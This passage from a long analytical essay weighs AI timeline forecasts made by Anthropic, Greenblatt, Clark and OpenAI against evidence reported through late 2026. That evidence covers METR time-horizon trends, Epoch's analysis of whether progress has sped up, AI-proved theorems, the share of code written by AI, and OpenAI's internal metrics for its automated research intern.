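Anthropic hadn't said what it expected to see in 2026, apart from Amodei's statement about code, so Greenblatt built a timeline for it. He adapted *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which something like powerful AI exists in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had got about as far as the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast allowed 17 months, up to March 2027, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time (17 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.63) and adjusted the details by hand.

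In his figures, a 3x speed-up means that AI is as valuable to the company as having all its research engineers do their engineering work, including meetings and design, three times as fast.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day of an engineer's work | Roughly met in April, on Greenblatt's estimates |
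| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks | Probably missed; most estimates are 2x or lower |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months | No published evidence of this on ordinary company tasks |
| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering | Nearly everything, much faster than people | Not shown |

The March milestone was nearly met. At the start of April 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x. He guessed that Anthropic's best internal model matched its engineers on tasks of around five hours. Those engineers already knew the relevant code, while the milestone's one-day tasks assumed an engineer who didn't and would therefore be slower. Later in April, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he raised his estimate for research engineering to about 1.75x.

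This is almost exactly what he had expected for December 2026. In November 2025, he forecast that AI would by then speed up engineers by 1.75x and typically manage tasks of nearly a day. By his own reckoning, then, progress in spring 2026 looked closer to the timeline he had laid out for Anthropic than to his own forecast.

AI reached one later milestone early. He had tentatively predicted that AI would complete huge, easily checked software projects from scratch, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language in C, in October or November 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) describes two such projects, on which AI did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work after he spent an hour or two on instructions. The code quality was low, and one result was mostly worse than the best free alternative. Still, he now thought AI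 could do such tasks half the time even when they would take a person between a month and several years. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked projects to be about 4 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, but it was about 20 times as long.

His explanation is that AI can write its own tests for such a project and keep trying until they pass, so individual mistakes don't matter much. Most AI research is different because experiments are expensive and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the AI's poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. This is why AI reached the compiler milestone without reaching the others. The path was based on a single scale of difficulty, but AI has improved much faster at some kinds of work than at others.

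The evidence suggests that the June milestone was missed. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up in coding as 2x. It also listed a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and a METR study that found only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Higher estimates are possible. METR (2026) modelled what it would mean that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. In one version of the model, researchers were 2.75 times as productive, which is close to the June milestone, but only if AI had made the coding itself at least 23 times faster. Greenblatt had said in advance that if the milestone appeared to have been met in June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to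 about 15%.

September's milestone included an AI that could do the job of a junior research engineer with a bit of management. OpenAI's results fell short of this, although its announcement that month that it had reached its automated research intern goal sounds like the same thing. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, which is a long way from finishing most tasks that take many months. By 5 December, no company had shown that AI could do all of its research engineering, let alone all of its research.

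### What the mathematics of 2026 counts for

One part of Amodei's definition has largely come true. AI systems now prove unsolved theorems, including some of the most famous. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). McLau's prediction had missed by a little over eight months. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that in early December an internal Anthropic model settled that problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

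These results also weaken the lenient reading on which powerful AI has to match only a few days or weeks of a laureate's work. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work in under four days. That is about a century of continuous work, or many human careers, and is roughly what Amodei's picture of many fast copies implies. It is less clear how much of the thinking was the agents' own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

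Anthropic's definition lists biology, computer science and engineering alongside mathematics. Computer science has a comparable result: *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain basic computations must take, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. But a computer can check a proof, so mathematics has the same property that made the huge software projects easy. Amodei made this distinction in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was almost certain about tasks that somebody can verify, and a little less so about planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He also argued that skills were already carrying over from the checkable tasks to the others. Unless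 he is right about that, the theorems are much weaker evidence about biology or management than about mathematics, where they are strong evidence.

Greenblatt's tests don't mention theorems. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail every test if it couldn't run a research programme or replace an office worker. A reader who marked Amodei's examples one by one would then find the forecast partly fulfilled, but one who used Greenblatt's automation tests would not.

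### What outsiders can't see

The public can't use the strongest systems. Both the operator proof and the computer science result came from internal models. Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would emerge, so the forecast could in principle come true inside a company before the system went on sale or anyone else knew about it. Greenblatt doubts that this would stay hidden for long, and Amodei told Patel in February that if such a system existed, "Everyone in Washington would know it." In the same conversation, he said, "We don't have that now."

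It is harder to see how much AI speeds up the staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Taken at face value, this would mean Anthropic had passed the June milestone three months early. Greenblatt disputed that reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), because people have moved towards the tasks that AI makes faster. They may need four times as long to do this week's work without AI, yet the company might gain no more from AI than if everyone worked 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic hadn't published the details of the survey. Greenblatt guessed that the overall figure was about 1.55x. He wrote that if he came to believe in a true 4x, his median date for the full automation of coding would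 move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic later accepted that the true effect in March was probably somewhat lower than 4x. It also said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that large gaps remained in its ability to choose which goals to pursue. This account describes the middle of the year, and outsiders have no equally direct account of what Anthropic's newest internal models can do.

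### Where the forecast stands

Both sides revised their forecasts towards each other in 2026. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, because models had beaten his expectations several times in a row.

Amodei told Patel that he had a "50/50" hunch of one to two years, or "maybe more like one to three", which runs from February 2027 to February 2029. He said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he similarly wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away or "considerably further out". Much of that range falls after July 2027.

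*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave at least a 60% chance, by the end of 2028, of an event close to Greenblatt's test on AI research. This allows a rough estimate for July 2027. If the monthly chance stayed constant from May 2026, a 60% chance over 32 months would imply about 33% over the 14 months to July 2027 (1 − 0.4^(14/32)). If the monthly chance rises as AI improves, which seems more likely, the figure for July 2027 is lower. Both figures are below the 50% that Greenblatt read into the original claim.

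The forecast isn't wrong yet, because almost seven months remain before his cut-off. But the milestones for June and September seem to have slipped, and Anthropic's leaders no longer talk as if early 2027 were the most likely date. The submission's weaker claim, "could emerge", has held up better, and the results in mathematics make it look more reasonable than it did in March 2025.

### AI writing 90% of the code

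Amodei made another prediction that month, and its deadline passed long ago. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke about a world in which AI writes 90% of the code. He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", so the deadline was 10 September 2025. He added that twelve months on, AI "may" be producing practically all of it, although a programmer would still have to specify the design.

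Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was far off. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. It gave Amodei an F. A chatbot's reading of surveys is a rough measure, but these estimates are too far below 90% for the imprecision to change the conclusion.

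Greenblatt chose the more generous reading, that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. Amodei had introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which gives this reading some support. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Greenblatt concluded from public remarks and private conversations that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared codebases, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Including throwaway code, such as scripts that are run once and deleted, would probably bring the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%, though this is hard to measure. Greenblatt marked the prediction as probably false based on merged code, because people usually mean merged code when they ask how much an engineer has written.

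People also disagreed about whether lines of code are worth counting. jessicata judged Amodei's prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant metric because a trivial program can print millions of them. One commenter replied that "the code" naturally means lines of code, even if they are a poor measure of productivity. The commenter probably read Amodei's words correctly, though jessicata is probably right that line counts don't measure what people wanted to know. Greenblatt guessed that AI writing 90% of the lines would make engineers less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would be of little value. In February 2026 Amodei more or less agreed, calling 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", far from AI doing 90% of the engineering. He estimated that coding models were speeding up the whole process by 15% to 20%.

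His defences of the prediction were less careful. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range wide enough for the prediction to be either wrong or right. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East published the claim without this qualification in the headline *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Greenblatt thought the failure to retract the prediction did more damage than the prediction itself. He advised readers to give little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks and more to precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany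 its models.

AI did reach the figure, but later than predicted. In January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI wrote all of their code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. These engineers probably use AI for more of their code than average. Anthropic reported that, across the company, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more are higher because they include scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote.

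Even the 80% is conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and automatic code generators, not people, produce some of the remaining lines. If those generators produced a ninth of all merged lines, Claude's 80% of the total would be 90% of the lines written by Claude or a person. So Anthropic probably reached 90% on a fair count around the spring of 2026, a bit over a year after Amodei spoke. Greenblatt had guessed in October that it would take 9 to 15 months.

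Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and roughly a 65% chance within six. By that interpretation, Amodei gave a 35% chance to what actually happened. A rival who gave it 80% would have scored better by log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.2 bits, where one bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability. Greenblatt estimated his own lead over Amodei at a little over one bit. That lead is real but small, and it depends on the generous reading of whose code counts.

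The statement's twelve-month deadline came in March 2026. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei wasn't exactly right but had erred mainly by being "too facile". The blogger had marked the date in his calendar a year earlier, expecting the prediction to look laughable. On a strict reading, AI wasn't writing essentially all of the code even at Anthropic, where its share was a little over 80% two months later. But Amodei had said only that we "may" be in such a world, and if that meant a 30% or 40% chance, the outcome doesn't prove him wrong.

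## Evidence from public trends

Developers who offer evidence for their timelines usually point to a trend. They argue that some measure of AI ability has been rising and, if it keeps rising at the same pace, will reach an important level in a particular year. To make such a forecast, a person chooses a measure, fits a curve to past results, decides what level counts as arrival, and calculates when the curve will reach it. The first three steps require judgment, so two careful people with the same data can reach dates that are years apart.

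### Choosing a measure

One candidate is pretraining loss, the L in the scaling-law formula, measured after the first stage of a model's training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. He was replying to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's loss curve in November. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss, among other measures, to set limits they wouldn't cross until they could monitor their models better.

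Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and is trained to repeat what works. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A forecaster who extrapolated loss would have seen almost no progress across the three Sonnets and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

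Benchmarks reflect both stages of training, and anyone can run the public ones. Most public arguments about timelines rely on them.

### Clark's case for 2028

*Automating AI Research*, Clark's May 2026 essay in issue 455 of his newsletter *Import AI*, makes the fullest argument from public trends by anyone at a leading developer. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he worked mainly from published papers and released products, so outsiders can check most of his evidence. He gave a probability of over 60% that an AI system able to build its own successor with no human involved would exist by the end of 2028, and 30% that one would exist by the end of 2027. He didn't expect one in 2026.

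| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Latest result Clark cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems that users reported in software projects | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a research paper and answer questions about the output | About 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
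| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small models further so that they do better on set tests | None given | 25% to 28%, against 51% for human researchers (April 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Speed up code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times as fast (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times as fast (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
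| METR's time horizon | Complete software tasks half the time | About 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |

On the training-speed test, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

SWE-Bench and CORE-Bench could measure little further progress by the time Clark wrote, and one of CORE-Bench's creators had declared it solved. Clark points out that near the top of a benchmark, errors in the test start to affect scores more than the system's skill does. In ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. High scores on such tests show that AI has acquired a skill, but forecasters can't extrapolate further progress from scores that have already reached the maximum.

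PostTrainBench is more directly relevant to the forecast because it has one model improve another. The human score comes from versions of the same small models, which researchers at leading companies trained. In April 2026, the best AI systems were about halfway to that score.

Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall pattern. This is reasonable if the flaws differ from test to test and roughly cancel out. But all six tests have answers that a computer can mark, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't correct for that.

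### Whether most AI research is routine

The benchmarks mostly cover engineering, so Clark needs another argument to cover research. He accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks it may not have to. He says researchers take a working system, give it more data or computing power, fix what breaks, and repeat. Much of their other work is rerunning old experiments with new settings, and an AI can choose the settings too. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. An uncreative AI could therefore still advance the field, though more slowly than a creative one.

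A sceptic can accept this description and reject the conclusion, because the tasks that take up most of researchers' time may not be the ones that limit their progress. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, research would be up to 20 times as fast, but Clark's forecast would be false because it allows no human involvement. Clark could answer that an AI might skip the last 5% and accept slower progress. The main dispute is whether it would then produce a real successor or only a slightly better-tuned copy of itself, and none of the six tests settles this.

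In May, the evidence of creativity was thin. A team of mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. Clark also thought his own view was slightly weakened because nothing more impressive had replaced Move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match. The theorems AI has proved since September are much better evidence of originality. But Clark had said that mathematics and computer science might be exceptions, and nearly all the new results come from those two fields.

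Clark gives 2027 only a 30% chance because of the need for creativity. Together, his two figures imply a 43% chance in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027 (0.30 ÷ 0.70). The earlier rough estimate of 33% by July 2027 assumed a constant monthly chance from May 2026. If Clark instead puts nothing on 2026 and the monthly chance is constant through 2027, that estimate falls to about 16% (1 − 0.7^0.5).

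Clark also wrote that if no AI has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in today's methods that human invention must fix. Much of his remaining 40% therefore presumably covers cases where the current approach stalls, rather than ones where it succeeds a few months late. His forecast can also be checked earlier, because he thought a model below the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

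### From 12 hours to 100

METR's time horizon is easier to turn into a date than the other measures Clark cites. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives an AI system the same tasks. It then fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

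A model's time horizon summarises uneven results. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Clark's figures rise from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. For the end of 2026, he cited a possible 100 hours, a figure from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. Cotra explained her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, her median forecast for December was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February, and she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

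Getting from 12 hours to 100 takes about 3.06 doublings (log₂(100 ÷ 12)). Opus 4.6 came out in early February, which left almost 11 months, so the horizon had to double every three and a half months.

METR (2026) originally found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the revised set of tasks it introduced in January 2026, the figure for models since 2023 was 4.3 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The pace needed to reach 100 hours is therefore close to the one METR later measured.

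The table starts from 12 hours in early February 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Length of task AI completes half the time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | January 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| A month's work (167 hours) | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| A year's work | April 2028 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
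| Ten years' work | April 2029 | December 2029 | May 2032 |

If the doubling time is twice what Cotra's figure implies, the horizon reaches 100 hours in late November 2027 instead of at the end of 2026. The delay is greater for longer tasks. For tasks that take a year of work, the dates in the fastest and slowest columns are 25 months apart. By Clark's deadline at the end of 2028, the horizon would be about five years of work at the fastest pace and about nine weeks at the slowest.

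It is also unclear which row corresponds to AI research without people. Cotra suggests that very long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage a project of any size by dividing it among themselves. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project into clean pieces might take two months. A forecaster who expects agents to be able to divide up the work this way can use the top row, while one who thinks research depends on years of accumulated understanding needs the bottom row. At METR's latest pace, the choice of row alone changes the forecast date by more than two years.

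### How solid the horizon figures are

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is equivalent to 13 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. The interval was this wide because METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

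The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November, but paying people to spend weeks on each one is expensive. As of January, METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most of the times in the November set are still estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's latest doubling time, that would shift a forecast date by a little over four months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled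 people, a possible bias that the check couldn't cover.

The choice of period matters more. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster could have defended any of the three, because the long record contains more data but the latest year better reflects current methods.

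Doubling the time horizon may also take more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. The tenfold rise in the horizon from 4 minutes to 40 between 2023 and 2024 therefore took much less improvement than the ninefold rise to 6 hours that followed. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which supports extrapolating from 12 hours, at least within the range of tasks that METR has tried.

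Faisal reported that by November, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week. When Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance, the trend suggested that models would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. A working week is well over that, but less than half of Cotra's figure of 100 hours. This shortfall doesn't show that the trend has slowed, because OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR had changed its tasks.

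### Whether progress has sped up

METR says its trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, so the shorter doubling times could partly reflect the new tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helps to rule this out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by looking at four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. It then added the next result and repeated the test.

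Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. For those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It allows systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

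Epoch's result makes it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks explains the whole speed-up. But the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Forecasters must also decide whether the faster pace will hold steady or keep increasing. In METR's 2025 analysis, steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In Epoch's tests, several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well as the two lines.

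If the length of tasks AI can complete next doubles in 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would go from 12 hours in February 2026 to a year's work in September 2027, seven months earlier than in the table. It would reach tasks of infinite length in February 2029, because the infinite series of doublings takes only 36 months in total (3.6 ÷ 0.1). That date comes entirely from the shape of the curve, so a developer who relies on such a curve needs a separate reason to expect it, such as AI speeding up AI research.

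### Work that is hard to check

Computers can grade METR's original tasks, as well as the software projects and proofs on which AI has done best. Reinforcement learning also needs quick grading, so developers train their models on the kind of work that benchmarks measure best.

In November, METR added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. According to Faisal, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below" it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, and Clark's forecast depends most on the skills they test.

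Hong (2026) found a similar gap for Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's index.

Defenders of the trend can reply that messy, hard-to-check work may follow the same trend with a delay. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with longer horizons in some and shorter ones in others. If horizons for messy work are shorter by a constant factor, dates based on benchmarks are too early by a fixed number of months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long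 as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. That would move the projected date for AI to complete a year's work from April 2028 to October 2029, well past Clark's deadline.

Naam argues that the gap is also widening. This would weaken the case for short timelines more than a fixed delay would, because it would mean that ability on real work is growing more slowly than benchmark performance. The 80% figures need care, though, because employees may give an AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If more than one in five tasks were impossible, no system could reach 80% overall. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI, but it is weaker evidence about how long the delay will last.

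### Computing power and better algorithms

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety considers it plausible that by 2030 AI will roughly match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its researchers base this view partly on trends in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, which have all grown for years while AI systems have become more capable. They expect developers to continue with the same general methods, and they see no reason why progress should stop at the human level. They also think that AI could speed up AI research, and they don't expect large jumps in ability without matching increases in these inputs.

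This argument shows that nothing obvious rules out 2030. That is enough to call 2030 plausible but not to give it a probability like Clark's 60%, because the researchers don't derive how much of each input AGI requires.

One objection to both arguments is that computing power can't keep multiplying, since money, chips and electricity are limited. Growth in reinforcement learning may slow sooner, because developers could increase it very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

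How much a slowdown would matter depends on what has been driving progress. Suppose computing power grows threefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it four times as useful, so the effective total grows twelvefold. Suppose also that ability rises by the same amount each time this total doubles. If computing power stopped growing, progress would continue at 56% of its old pace (log 4 ÷ log 12), and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about six and a half months. If instead computing power had grown sixfold and algorithms had contributed only a factor of two, progress would fall to 28% of its old pace, and the doubling time would be about 13 months.

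Kaplan's account suggests that the milder case is closer to the truth. He wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" still leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, outsiders who overestimated the computing power used to train a model must have underestimated how much its algorithms had improved.

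Progress still depends on chips. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A shortage would therefore slow progress both directly and by delaying better algorithms, so 56% is too optimistic for a long shortage.

Most public trends also leave out the newest systems, which can hide a change in the pace of progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public Claude models alone fit a single jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this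 explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included.

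## Evidence from inside the companies

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published more and more data about their own research, and both now cite it when they discuss how soon AI might do that research without people. If AI is speeding up AI research, a trend fitted to earlier years will give dates that are too late, and the speed-up should appear inside the companies first. Their staff also use new models before the public can. Because OpenAI now aims to build an automated researcher, data about research is more relevant to its predictions than exam scores are.

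OpenAI published its first big set of figures on 6 September 2026. The company argued that the law should require it and its rivals to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the same weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

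Some of these figures measure inputs, such as the hours agents run and what their computing would cost. Others measure activity (code written, experiments run) or how often an agent completes the task a researcher gave it. A few try to measure research progress, meaning how fast the company's models improve. A predicted date for automated research depends mostly on research progress, which is the hardest of these to measure.

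### The research intern, from announcement to verdict

In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget. Neither phrase includes a test for whether a system qualifies.

By March 2026, OpenAI's first goal had become an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) in MIT Technology Review. In the same article, Pachocki described the later goal as a whole research lab in a data centre, made of systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do.

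When OpenAI declared the intern goal met in September, it defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had kept the task length from the March definition but dropped "autonomous" and added "well-defined" and "under human direction". This isn't necessarily a retreat, because human interns also work under direction and Altman had originally spoken of an assistant. But a system that needs a person to get it unstuck twice during a three-day task could meet the September definition and fail the March one.

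The definition also does not specify a success rate. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and needed help with 55% of those successes. They would have completed 27% alone (0.60 × 0.45), and these tasks last a day at most. OpenAI has probably reached its goal if that meant a system that can sometimes do a few days' work with help, but the published figures suggest it has not if that meant a system that usually does so alone.

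Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. The objection is fair, though a company intent on flattering itself would probably not have volunteered the intervention figure. An outside checker would have needed a definition that included a success rate and was fixed before the deadline, and a random sample of the tasks researchers actually assigned, including abandoned ones. The checker would also have needed logs of every human intervention, a way to test the estimates of how long a person would take, and the right to publish a negative result.

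The March 2028 goal has the same gap. OpenAI describes a system that advances deep learning and alignment "under human supervision" but doesn't say how much supervision the system could need and still meet the goal. OpenAI has more than a year to specify this before the goal is due.

### Agent hours, spending, code and experiments

In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. By October, the median was $2,400 and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026),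 in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the top of the range at $23,000 a day.

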